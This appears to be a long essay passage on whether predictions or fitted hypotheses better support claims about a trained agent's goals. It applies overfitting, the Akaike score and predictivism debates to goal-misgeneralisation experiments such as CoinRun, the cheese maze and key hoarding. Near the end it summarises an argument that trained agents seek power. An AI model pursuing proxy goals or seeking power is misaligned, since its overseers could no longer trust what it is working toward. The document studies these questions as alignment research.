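Running new mazes also removes the need to count goals. The researcher can search as many goals as they like in one batch, choose the winner, and then test it in 82 fresh mazes. The match rate in the fresh mazes will be within 0.15 of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many goals the researcher tried or would have tried. This can take fewer mazes overall, since a first batch of 100 and a second of 82 total 182, compared with the 236 needed for the best of 1,000 goals. But the researcher must test only one goal in the fresh mazes and report the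 result, even if the goal fails.

### Overfitting and the Akaike score

Every goal on the list so far has been a fixed claim. A goal with adjustable parts can fit more results, and one with enough adjustable parts can fit any result. Charles Peirce compared the search for something that all one's instances share to geometry, where one can draw a curve through any series of points.

A perfect fit is suspicious when the data contain random errors. If an agent sometimes blunders, a hypothesis that matches all its choices has overfitted by matching the blunders too, and will often predict new choices less well than a simpler hypothesis would. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about noon fits these times only roughly, but is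 a better guide to later arrivals than the hypothesis that it comes at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 in rotation, which fits them exactly.

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to correct for this. Take a model with k adjustable numbers and set them so that the model makes the data as probable as it can. Call that probability L. The model's Akaike score is

log L − k,

and a higher score is better. The fitted model does better on these data than it would, on average, on new data from the same source. Subtracting k corrects for the difference.

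For example, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a blue object in each of 100 mazes, with ten mazes for each of ten floor colours. The agent takes the red object 80 times. It takes red ten times out of ten on one floor colour, nine times on two colours, eight on four, seven on two, and six on one.

| Hypothesis | k | log L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers red, equally strongly on every floor | 1 | −50.0 | −51.0 |
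| Prefers red, with a different strength for each floor colour | 10 | −45.5 | −55.5 |
| Has a separate preference in every maze | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The hypothesis with ten strengths fits better than the one with a single strength, but the improvement isn't worth nine extra numbers. The hypothesis in the last row resembles Rohin Shah's function that fits any behaviour. It matches every choice and gets the worst score. (The score isn't reliable for that row, because its derivation assumes plenty of data for each adjustable number.)

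Hitchcock and Sober use overfitting to explain when prediction matters. In their example, Penny Predictor forms a theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the cases they distinguish. To apply them to the red and blue objects, suppose Penny had seen only forty of the hundred mazes when she stated her hypothesis.

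If Penny and Annie both say that the agent prefers red equally strongly on every floor, Penny's having predicted sixty mazes adds no evidence, because they have the same hypothesis with the same score. If Annie instead proposes a different strength for each floor colour, the reader can compute both scores and prefer Penny's hypothesis by about 4.4 points, without needing to know who predicted what.

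Prediction helps when the reader doesn't know what the hypotheses are, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them. Annie may have overfitted all hundred mazes. Penny can't have fitted the blunders in sixty mazes she hadn't seen, and her success there suggests that she didn't overfit the first forty either. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a bad method only if people don't guard against overfitting. They take no position on how often real scientists are in each situation. Someone who reads that an agent is pursuing a certain goal usually knows the hypothesis but not how it was reached, so a successful prediction should often strengthen the evidence somewhat.

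Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, disputes the inference from Penny's success to her method. Hitchcock and Sober argue that accurate prediction is evidence that a theorist balanced simplicity against fit instead of overfitting. Their argument relies on two inequalities between likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of some evidence if a given claim is true. Lee contends that we have no good reason to believe the second inequality, and that the argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation.

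Even if accurate prediction is evidence of a careful method, it may be weak evidence. Suppose a researcher who balanced simplicity and fit would predict the sixty mazes accurately with probability 0.9, and one who overfitted would do so with probability 0.6. If we had thought the two methods equally likely, Penny's success would raise the probability that she used the careful one only from 0.5 to 0.6. The difference between the methods could easily be smaller for mazes much like those she had already seen, since an overfitted hypothesis often predicts nearly as well on such mazes.

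The Akaike score also has no penalty for the number of hypotheses somebody tried, only for the adjustable numbers in each one. If Annie tried 1,000 goals with one adjustable number each, every goal would lose one point, and luck would still have inflated the best score. So a reader who can compute both scores may still need to know how Annie found her hypothesis, unless they can judge how plausible it was without the data.

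*Simplicity in Model Selection* points out that Akaike's derivation assumes the true process is among those the model allows. The chapter also objects to treating Akaike's score as a general argument for simplicity. The choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's, for example, didn't depend on random errors in the data. An agent's choices contain random errors, so the score can help a researcher decide how many preference strengths to fit. But the score concerns new data from the same source, so it can't be used to predict whether the agent will still go for red objects in an untested kind of maze.

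### Networks that fit the noise

Modern neural networks seem to cast doubt on this argument. Many have more adjustable numbers than training examples, and they can fit noisy data exactly, including the errors, yet still predict new data well. If fitting data closely doesn't make a network's predictions unreliable, one might ask why it should make a researcher's hypothesis about a goal unreliable.

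*What is overfitting?* traces part of the puzzle to two uses of the word "overfitting". People sometimes mean that a model does much worse on new data than on its training data, and sometimes that a complicated model does worse on new data than a simpler one would. The success of these networks is surprising only if we expect simpler models to generalise better. The abstract then treats simplicity as a stand-in for how well supported a model is, and argues that a close fit should count against a model only in comparison with an equally well-supported rival that fits less closely. This is close to Howson's view of fitted hypotheses.

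Fitting a goal to an agent's past choices can make forecasts worse, depending on how the exceptions are described. Suppose an agent heads for the lamp in 98 of 100 levels, and a researcher concludes that it "wants the lamp, except in levels 14 and 37". This hypothesis fits every choice, including two that were probably blunders. The exceptions do no harm because they apply only to those two levels, so the forecast for a new level is the same as under "it wants the lamp". If the researcher instead notices that both levels had tall shelves and writes "except where there are tall shelves", two probable blunders will spoil the forecast for every new level with tall shelves. People looking for an explanation usually prefer the second kind of exception because it sounds like a reason.

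Training also chooses among the functions that fit the data, and it tends towards simple ones. We have no evidence that researchers choose among goals in a similarly helpful way. They may prefer goals that a person would have in the agent's place, or goals that would make an interesting paper. The number of adjustable parts is therefore a poor guide to how far we can trust a network or a researcher, and we need to test their forecasts on data they haven't used.

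Researchers discovered that networks can fit noise in their training data and still predict well by testing them on new data. The fit to the training data couldn't have shown this, because it is just as good when a network has memorised nonsense. If a researcher uses a network to model an agent's preferences, an exact fit needn't count against the model, but it isn't a reason to trust it either.

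Good performance on new data may still not extend to new kinds of situation. The CoinRun agent, a trained network, reliably completed levels it had never seen only when the coin was at the right-hand end.

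## Does a correct prediction vouch for the reasoning that produced it?

Fudging, searching and overfitting are reasons to distrust a fitted hypothesis. A successful prediction may also be a reason to trust whoever made it. Someone who correctly forecasts what an agent will do probably has a good method, so we should take their other forecasts more seriously.

The best-known example comes from *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988). A reciter watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, which land heads or tails in a seemingly random order. When asked for the first 100 outcomes, the reciter repeats those 99 and adds that the hundredth will be heads. A forecaster predicts all 100 outcomes before the first toss, including heads on the hundredth, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be correct. The people Maher asked gave the reciter's prediction for the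 hundredth toss a probability of about 1/2 and the forecaster's a probability near 1.

The reciter and the forecaster make the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 outcomes agree with it. But hardly anybody could guess 99 tosses correctly, so the forecaster must have some way of telling how the coin will land, which the reciter has not shown.

### The prior probability of a reliable method

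Let H be the claim about all 100 tosses and E the outcomes of the first 99. M means that the person's method produced H, and O means that the person knew those outcomes beforehand. Maher's version of predictivism is

P(H | M, E, not O) > P(H | M, E, O).

To prove it, Maher assumes that a method is either completely reliable, which we can call R, or no better than chance. He first shows that

P(R | M, E, not O) > P(R | M, E, O).

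A method that got the 99 tosses right without being told the results is more likely to be reliable. Its hundredth call is therefore more likely to be right, which gives the original inequality.

The argument works only if P(R), our probability before any tosses that the method is reliable, is neither 0 nor 1. If we were sure the method was reliable, we would trust the last call whether or not the person had seen the other 99 tosses. If we were sure it was random, we would give the last call a 1/2 chance of being right in both cases. With 99 tosses, even a tiny P(R) is enough, because the chance of guessing them all correctly is less than one in 600 billion billion billion.

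Maher also has to assume that the choice between asking for a prediction and showing the results carries no information. Suppose an experimenter tosses the coin in advance and asks for predictions only when the hundredth toss landed tails. A forecaster who gets the first 99 right and then predicts heads for the hundredth is certain to be wrong. A company could create a similar problem by inviting outside forecasts only for agents that had done something unexpected.

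Tests of agents usually involve far fewer than 99 choices. Suppose Ines has seen only an agent's training record, and forecasts which of two objects it will go to in each of ten mazes. We think there is a 5% chance that she has a completely reliable method, and that otherwise she is guessing. If all ten calls are correct, the probability that her method is reliable becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,024) = 0.98.

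*Howson on Novel Prediction* (Hudson, 2006) gives a simple way to work out from this how likely her next call is to be right. The call is right if her method is reliable, and has an even chance if it isn't.

| Correct calls in a row | Probability that the method is reliable | Probability that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

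A researcher who watched the agent run the ten mazes and then listed its choices would still be in the top row. Their list is as accurate as Ines's, but we would give their forecast for the eleventh maze only a 0.53 probability of being correct.

The assumption that a method is either perfect or useless makes little difference, and Maher later dropped it. If a good method is right about each maze 90% of the time, ten correct predictions still raise the probability that Ines has a good method to 95%.

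The starting figure of 5% matters much more. If we had started at one in a thousand, ten correct calls would have brought us only to about 51%. Worrall doubts that we can say how reliable a method is unless we can reconstruct it. In a new field like goal attribution, few forecasters have a track record, so we could reasonably start from 5% or one in a thousand, and three correct calls wouldn't settle much in either case.

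Maher argues that scientists do reason in this way, and cites Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871. The table arranged 62 known elements, and Mendeleev described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists had little faith in looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. But after chemists found two of Mendeleev's three elements, they became much more confident about the third, and the Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before the third was found. Two more elements that fit the table add little evidence to the first 62, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions had made chemists trust Mendeleev's method. Douglas and Magnus are more cautious, because historians still disagree about whether the predictions or the table's fit with known elements persuaded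 chemists.

### A forecaster picked out of many

Barnes imagines a community of people who forecast coin tosses. Douglas and Magnus observe that if the community is large enough, a successful member looks like a lottery winner.

Suppose 1,000 people forecast the ten mazes, and the organiser introduces us to one who got them all right. Choosing the person this way needn't weaken the inference that their method is reliable. If each forecaster independently had a 5% chance of having a reliable method, we would expect about fifty reliable forecasters and fewer than one lucky guesser, so the person we meet would still be 98% likely to be reliable.

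But good methods may be much rarer than that. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that anyone in the group has a reliable method, that at most one person does, and that everybody else guesses. Those with perfect scores would then include, on average, 0.05 reliable forecasters and nearly one lucky guesser, so the person we meet has only about a 5% chance of being reliable. If that person goes on to call ten more mazes correctly, the chance rises to 98%, because we chose this forecaster before the new calls.

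One person can produce the same effect by making many forecasts. *The predicting community* (Barnes, 2009) gives the example of Jeane Dixon, an astrologer famous for predicting President Kennedy's assassination. She made many more predictions that failed, which people largely ignored. A researcher who comments on dozens of agents and later quotes only the correct forecasts will look just as gifted.

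Syrjänen thinks this problem affects science in general. Many theorists compete over long periods, so we should expect some to make impressive predictions even if their theories are false. How far this applies to a forecast about an agent depends on how many other people made forecasts about the same test, which readers often can't find out.

### Lists and patterns

Marc Lange (2001) changed one detail of the coin case. The tosses now alternate strictly between tails and heads. The forecaster again calls 99 of them in advance while the reciter watches, and both say that the next toss will continue the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would now trust the two about equally. Lange concluded that the difference in Maher's case did not come from prediction as such.

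He explained it with Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a claim whose parts are so unrelated that establishing one gives no reason to believe the others. One of Syrjänen's examples is the claim that gravity bends light and the Moon is 385,000 kilometres away. A random-looking list of 100 tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction too, so the reciter's 99 correct entries don't support the last one. If somebody called those 99 in advance, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. When the tosses alternate between heads and tails, anyone can see the pattern, so it hardly matters whether somebody called them in advance.

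Lange suggests that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions, because scientists add an unrelated piece to a theory to deal with an awkward result. His example is Hendrik Lorentz, who held that light travels through a medium called the aether. When experiments failed to detect any motion through it, Lorentz added the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Neither this hypothesis nor the rest of the theory gained support from evidence for the other, and Lange thinks this is essentially why Einstein rejected the addition as ad hoc.

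A goal hypothesis can also be a list, and whether the list is an arbitrary conjunction depends on the agent's training. Suppose a researcher says that an agent in a video game wants coins, keys and blue doors. The list is arbitrary if seeing the agent go for coins and keys in a new kind of level wouldn't make us more confident that it will go for blue doors there. If training rewarded all three, we should become more confident, because the same process probably produced all three tendencies. But if training rewarded only coins and keys, and the researcher added blue doors after seeing the agent go through two of them, correct predictions about coins and keys are almost no evidence about doors.

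Worrall objects that whether data look arbitrary always depends on the theory one has. The recorded positions of Mars, for example, may seem to follow no rule until one knows Kepler's laws. This seems right, and it explains why prediction helps some readers more than others. Someone who doesn't know how the agent was trained can't tell whether anything connects the three items. If the researcher listed them before the test and the agent went for all three, that reader has reason to think they are connected. A reader with the training record can check for the connection directly. Syrjänen argues more generally that if scientists can reliably recognise arbitrary conjunctions, it no longer matters whether anyone predicted the result.

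### White's archer

Roger White (2003) starts by pointing out that a theory implies a result as a matter of logic, so there is no need to explain why the two fit. We do need to explain how the theorist managed to choose, out of all possible theories, one that implies the result. People sometimes overlook this and argue that if nobody built a theory to fit a result, only the theory's truth can explain why it fits.

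White compares the theorist to an archer whose aim may or may not be good. A theorist might arrive at a theory that implies the result by designing it to do so, or by using a method that reliably aims at the truth. If we know that the theorist designed the theory to fit the result, the fit is no evidence about their aim. If they didn't, the fit is evidence that their aim is good, and so that the theory is true.

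So far this is much like Maher's argument. But White also claims that prediction would keep its advantage even for someone who had all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge. That person still wouldn't know exactly how reliable the community's instruments and principles for weighing evidence are, and each successful prediction is a reason to trust them more.

Suppose Ines knows everything about the training of the agent that learned to fetch a red box from under a lamp, and concludes that it is 70% likely to be pursuing the lamp. She can still doubt whether she is good at judging training records. If the agent then goes to the lamp, she has a little more reason to trust her judgement of the next agent. If she had watched the test first, she could hardly have told whether her 70% came from the training record or from the result.

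On White's account, a prediction counts only because it is a sign of reliable theorising. This makes his view a weak form of predictivism by the usual definition, although he calls it strong. His view is also compatible with Howson's claim that timing is irrelevant for an ideal reasoner, because such a reasoner has no doubts about their own judgement that a successful prediction could remove.

### What the forecaster believed

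Maher and White say little about what makes a method reliable. Barnes attributes reliability to the forecaster's true background beliefs. When a credible scientist backs a theory before the result is in, colleagues can infer that the scientist has some reason for doing so, which is slight evidence for the theory. If the result agrees with the theory, colleagues also become more confident in that reason, which supports the theory further. Barnes thinks Mendeleev's predictions could persuade chemists of his beliefs about the elements and how to study them, while fitting the elements he already knew about could not.

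Syrjänen objects that all this depends on trust, which a scientist who accommodates can also earn. If a trustworthy colleague strongly backs a theory after seeing the result, we should infer that they have further reasons too. This is a good objection to giving extra credit for backing a theory early. But if the colleague needed the result in order to back the theory, we can't use it to judge whether those further reasons are sound. The objection doesn't refute this part of Barnes's argument, which is essentially Maher's argument with beliefs in place of a method.

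A correct prediction may also support the wrong beliefs. Suppose Ines thinks agents learn to pursue whatever they can see from furthest away, so she predicts that the agent will go to the lamp. Someone who thinks agents pursue the brightest object would make the same prediction, so the result supports both beliefs.

It is even harder to know what a successful prediction supports when no explanation lies behind it. Douglas and Magnus give the example of Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits. It correctly predicted the distance to Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but astronomers then found Neptune far from where the formula put it. Nobody had a theory of why the formula should hold, so it was easy to dismiss the two successes as flukes.

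Douglas and Magnus add that background beliefs can lead to correct predictions without being true of anything we can't observe. Ines's belief might help her predict behaviour well even if nothing inside the agent resembles a goal. That would often be enough for someone who mainly wants to know what the agent will do next.

### From one agent to the next

Ines's belief about visibility is a theory of how training forms goals, and so it applies to other agents. We can state it as follows: if two objects always appear together in training, the agent learns to pursue the one it can see from further away. Give this theory a prior probability of 0.2. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of going to the lamp if the theory is true and a 0.5 chance if it is false. When the agent goes to the lamp, the theory's probability rises to

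0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31.

Another agent learned to reach a well that always had a flagpole beside it. The flagpole is visible from further away than the well. The lamp test raises the probability that this agent would choose the flagpole over the well from 0.58 to 0.62.

That gain from one success is small, but further successes add to it. If the theory makes correct forecasts about five different agents, its probability rises to 0.83, and so does the probability that its forecast for a sixth is correct. If the agent in the lamp test had gone to the box instead, the theory's probability would have fallen from 0.2 to about 0.05. So when somebody forecasts from a general view of training, as the AI researcher Alex Turner did for an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, a wrong forecast would count against that general view as well as the claim about that one agent.

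A researcher who watches the lamp test might instead conclude only that "this agent wants the lamp". A hundred levels might make that almost certain, but to predict anything about flagpoles, the researcher would also need some view about why the agent came to want the lamp.

Howson could correctly reply that the recording supports the visibility theory equally well whether or not anyone predicted the result, so the researcher can still use it as evidence after thinking of the theory. But the researcher could just as easily propose that agents learn to pursue the brighter object, the higher one or the one they notice first, since all of these lead to the lamp. A theory of training fitted to one agent is no better supported than a fitted goal until somebody tests it on agents for which these explanations predict different behavior.

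The calculation also assumes that the theory is equally likely to hold for every agent. Five successes with small game-playing agents might be weak evidence that the theory holds for a language model, which is trained very differently.

### When the method is already known

Howson and Allan Franklin objected in 1991 that Mendeleev's case is unlike the coin case, because his method was his theory of the periodic table. That theory implied the new elements whether or not he already knew of them, so in their view the elements support it equally either way. They imagine him publishing the table after chemists had found the elements, and revealing only later that he had worked it out beforehand. They say it would be absurd for this to make chemists more confident in the table.

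Hudson replies that the story shows only that the timing of the discoveries doesn't matter. If Mendeleev didn't use the new elements to construct the table, they count as use-novel whenever they were discovered. Hudson maintains that use-novel results give more support than results used in the construction, provided people had doubted that the method was reliable. The advantage shrinks as P(R), the prior probability that the method is reliable, approaches 1.

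Howson and Franklin seem to be right about methods that anybody can apply. Suppose Ines writes a program that takes a training record and returns a goal. Others can run it on the records of ten old agents whose test results are already public. If the program applies one simple rule and gets all ten right, its success is as impressive as ten correct forecasts. If it contains a list of the ten agents and their goals, its success is worthless as evidence, and anyone who reads the program can see why. We don't need to know when Ines wrote the program in either case. The same holds for published techniques such as latent policy gradients, which is meant to predict an agent's preferences from its training, as long as others can understand them well enough to rule out a hidden list.

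If we also know how reliable the program is, its latest success adds no evidence about its next prediction. A program that we know is right 90% of the time has a 90% chance of being right about the next agent, whether or not it was right about the last one. Dellsén describes the opposite case, in which we know that a hypothesis came from a completely random process. If Ines chose her answers by tossing a coin, her ten correct calls were luck, and her eleventh has an even chance of being correct.

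Worrall goes further and sees no need to consider the forecaster at all. If a seismologist correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row, Worrall would credit the theory behind the predictions, however the seismologist arrived at it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own. Lipton similarly objected that scientists should evaluate theories rather than theorists.

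These objections work when there is a stated theory to credit. But Ines may look through a training record and feel fairly sure that the agent will go for the lamp, without being able to say how she weighed the features. Nobody else can then apply her method to old agents. She could try it on them herself, but only if she hasn't already heard how they behaved. So to test her judgement, we have to ask her to forecast results she doesn't know, and count how many forecasts are right.

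## What happened when researchers predicted how game-playing agents would behave?

In 2019, researchers proposed tests similar to moving the coin in CoinRun and wrote down what they expected to happen. The other researchers, who moved the coin, reported on versions of these tests in 2021 and 2022. Because the proposals and results are dated, we can check which claims about an agent's goal came before the behaviour and which came after.

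### What the proposals expected

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but nothing for picking up a key. The training mazes would have many chests and few keys. An agent that only went after keys would do well there, because it would keep running into chests on the way. Barnett hoped training would produce this kind of agent. In a maze with many keys and few chests, he expected it to spend all its time collecting keys and get no reward.

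He also said that success would mean an agent that found its way around a maze much larger than any in training and collected many keys, but opened few chests or none. As a further check, he suggested programming two agents by hand, one to collect keys and one to open chests, and seeing which the trained agent resembled more. This was an unusually clear goal hypothesis because it came with a rival goal and a way to tell the two apart.

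In a proposal also from 2019, Evan Hubinger described an agent that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might get lost, go to the end of the maze as intended, or competently go to the arrow instead. Hubinger didn't say which he expected. He suspected that agents pick up substitute goals that are easier to pursue or simpler to describe than the real one, but he wanted experiments to test this.

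Rohin Shah, who had written a similar proposal, was more definite in a comment. He assumed the agent would use a recurrent network, which has a memory. If only the arrow moved, he thought the agent would more likely than not still navigate competently, either to the end of the maze or to the arrow. If the maze also got larger, he thought it would more likely than not fail altogether. These forecasts were about the agent's abilities rather than its goals. Shah doubted it was worth finding out which wrong goals networks tend to learn, since there are so many.

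### A corner, a gem and a hoard of keys

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, described the first experiments of this kind on 23 June 2021. (jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name.) Langosco and colleagues published the fuller paper in 2022.

One experiment put Hubinger's idea into practice by training an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It still found its way through the maze, as Shah had thought likely if the target was the only thing that moved.

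However, Hubinger had worried about an agent that follows a visible object, the arrow, when it should go to a place, whereas the agent in the experiment went to a place when it should have followed a visible object. The arrow example would have been wrong as a forecast that agents follow visible markers.

Hubinger's more general suspicion, that agents learn simpler goals, can be made to fit the result. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agent preferred the corner because going there is simple in terms of actions, like moving right in CoinRun. A commenter, adamShimi, replied that getting to the top right corner of a maze seems much more complicated than always moving right. Nobody had said beforehand how to measure simplicity. If the agent had gone for the cheese, someone could have argued that a yellow object is simpler than a corner. The result therefore gives little support to the claim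 that agents learn the simpler goal.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The 2021 account describes different objects. In that version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem and then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, so there too it followed the familiar colour over the familiar shape.

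Neither account mentions a forecast of this result. jbkjr and Langosco said that when training doesn't determine the choice, it depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. They could have given the same explanation if the agent had chosen the red line.

Choosing the goal after seeing the results does little harm here, because there were only two obvious candidates. By the earlier calculation, 98 trials are enough to estimate a match rate to within 15 percentage points, even when a researcher picks the better of two goals this way. The agent clearly prefers this yellow gem to this red line. But because every trial offered the same two objects, we can't tell whether it seeks yellow objects, avoids red ones or goes to whichever is brighter.

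The third experiment followed Barnett's proposal. The agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys and tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

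Barnett predicted the hoarding two years before anybody reported it. He was wrong, or at least too bold, about the chests, because the agent did open some. Both accounts describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In that description, the chest visits are an accommodation added to Barnett's prediction about the keys.

The added half could also be interpreted in other ways. adamShimi suggested that the agent might want to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, and asked whether it went to the chests once it had every key. An agent with that goal would also hoard keys, but it would then go straight to the remaining chests, while an agent that only sometimes visits chests might wander. The 2022 paper kept the original description without answering the question. A comparison with two hand-programmed agents, like Barnett's, might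 have helped, but neither account reports one.

### A wall the agent could walk through

Langosco and colleagues went furthest in testing a goal they had already named with CoinRun. The 2021 account described the agent's goal as something like getting to the end of the level, and that description already fit more than one network. In 2020, other researchers had analysed their own CoinRun agent and found that it seemed to value the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco ran that agent in levels with the coin moved, it ran to the end of the level, just as theirs did.

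But the end of the level has a tall wall, and an agent pursuing the wall would have behaved in the same way. Evidence from inside the network even favoured the wall over the coin as the goal. The network has an actor output, which chooses the next move, and a critic output, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the agent doesn't use them when it moves. In 2021 the researchers noticed that the estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin. In the later paper they averaged the estimates over 950 images and found that the average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

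The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent pursuing the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The actual agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. They concluded that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

This result counts as new evidence for "move right" because the researchers had not used it to arrive at that goal. It was also a fairly severe test, since an agent pursuing the wall would probably have behaved differently. It wasn't perfectly severe, because training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stop there. An agent pursuing the wall might have run through it because it hadn't learned to stay.

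We can add this test to the earlier CoinRun calculation, which gave the right-hand end a probability of 0.64, the coin 0.14 and the wall 0.21. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an agent would pass through the wall and keep going with a probability of 0.95 if it wants to go right, 0.5 if it wants a coin and expects to find one at the far right, and 0.2 if it wants the wall. The new probabilities are then 0.84 for going right, 0.10 for the coin and 0.06 for the wall. Going right is now about fourteen times as probable as the wall, up from three times after the first test. The other 113 passes add little, because whatever made the agent run through the wall once would probably do so every time.

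The test also showed that the original wording was somewhat vague. In 2021, "get to the end of the level" and "move right" seemed to be the same goal. Until the wall became permeable, nobody had needed to decide whether the end of the level meant the wall or the furthest point the agent could reach. If it means the wall, an agent that runs through it has gone past its goal, and the result counts against the earlier wording too. If it means the furthest reachable point, the result supports that wording.

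### What the earlier paper had revealed about the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions reached the cheese more often. But the researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still used location as a guide unless the training region was quite large.

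Someone who generalised from CoinRun might well have been surprised too, since placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels had greatly improved the agents there. But those coins could be anywhere in the level, whereas the cheese was still towards the upper right even when it was placed within a larger region.

In early 2023 a team led by Alex Turner studied one of these agents, which they called the mouse. In its training mazes, which ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 region at the top right. The mouse started at the bottom left and could see the whole maze. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes carried on towards the top right.

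The published graph had therefore already shown part of this behaviour. A reader could see that an agent trained with a 5-by-5 region would often miss cheese placed elsewhere, and that it would use location as a guide. But the graph showed only how often each agent got the cheese, so a reader couldn't tell from it how the mazes where the mouse went for the cheese differed from those where it didn't.

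### Asking other people to forecast

Before publishing its findings on 11 March 2023, the team invited others to predict them. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner posted under the user name TurnTrout, described the agent's training and listed questions for readers to answer. The team members had recorded their own predictions during the project, to guard against hindsight and to notice when they were really surprised. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed those predictions.

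The questionnaire's title refers to shard theory, which Turner favours. According to this theory, training gives a network several drives, or shards, each of which is stronger in situations like those where it earned reward in the past. One question asked for credences in three descriptions of the mouse. It might plan towards a single objective, it might have several goals that different situations activate, or it might have something weirder than either. Four respondents gave these percentages:

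| Respondent | One objective | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Second | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Third | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | No figure | 99 |

The team concluded that the mouse had not learned a single goal, and said that recent predictors had expected this. Most of these respondents did expect it, but it is hard to say who predicted best. The fourth respondent wrote that the figure for several goals would depend on the definition, which the questionnaire didn't provide. Other questions asked what the team would conclude, and the same respondent refused to forecast that. A respondent who knew that the team favoured shard theory could have done well on such questions without knowing anything about the mouse.

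The questions about behaviour were easier to check. Several respondents expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close. One, who admitted discussing the results with the team, guessed that it would turn aside for cheese within about five squares and ignore cheese farther away. Another also expected a distance threshold, and a third thought the mouse would switch behaviours once mazes reached a certain size. They were right that the mouse would go to both places, but the team found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. In one maze, the mouse ignored cheese only two squares from where it started.

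More detailed questions covered which distances would matter after accounting for the others. One respondent was 90% confident that the mouse would take the cheese more often when the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand square was short, and 92% confident that the same would hold for the number of steps between them. The first forecast was correct. The second is harder to judge, because fewer steps did go with taking the cheese more often when the team looked at that distance alone, but the effect reversed when they included the other distances. The question was about the effect with the other distances included, so the forecast failed as written, though the team thought the reversal meant nothing.

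Another commenter pointed out that people who record only the result they expect can explain a failed prediction however they like and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. The commenter suggested that they also write down what they would expect if a particular assumption were false.

### Turner's forecast and Krakovna's reply

Turner had also made a forecast before the project, and later used it in an argument with Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher. Krakovna had argued that trained agents can be expected to seek power. She assumed that an agent learns a goal picked at random from all those compatible with its training, meaning goals that would have earned full reward in training if pursued, whatever they would lead the agent to do outside training.

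Turner objected that the mouse's behaviour was very unlikely under this assumption, because most compatible goals have nothing to do with cheese or the top right-hand corner once the mouse leaves its training mazes. A compatible goal might reward the mouse in new mazes only for standing on the bottom left-hand square. Turner thought that agents develop motivations related to obvious correlates of past reward. He said he had used this view to register a prediction before seeing how the mouse behaved outside training. He predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and search harder for cheese once there.

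A simplified calculation shows how strong the objection is. If a random goal is equally likely to favour any of the 625 squares in a 25-by-25 maze, it has a 4% chance (25/625) of favouring one in the 5-by-5 region. If Turner's view gave an 80% chance of a tendency to go to that region, observing the tendency would favour his view over a random goal by 20 to 1. Shah's function that fits any behaviour has the same weakness as the random goal.

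The 20 to 1 ratio would be the same if Turner had formed his view after watching the mouse. But registering the forecast fixed what "obvious correlates" meant. The phrase could have covered the colour yellow, moving up and right, or the ends of corridors, and someone who already knew the behaviour could have chosen whichever fitted.

The credit the forecast deserves depends on what Turner knew and how precise he had been. In one of his two versions, he predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue cheese and sometimes go to the top-right region, and almost any mixture of the two would have satisfied that. He also described the forecast as "a prediction fairly like" the one he quoted, which suggests that he was paraphrasing. The result may also have been available already when he made the forecast, because the graph of region sizes had been public since 2022.

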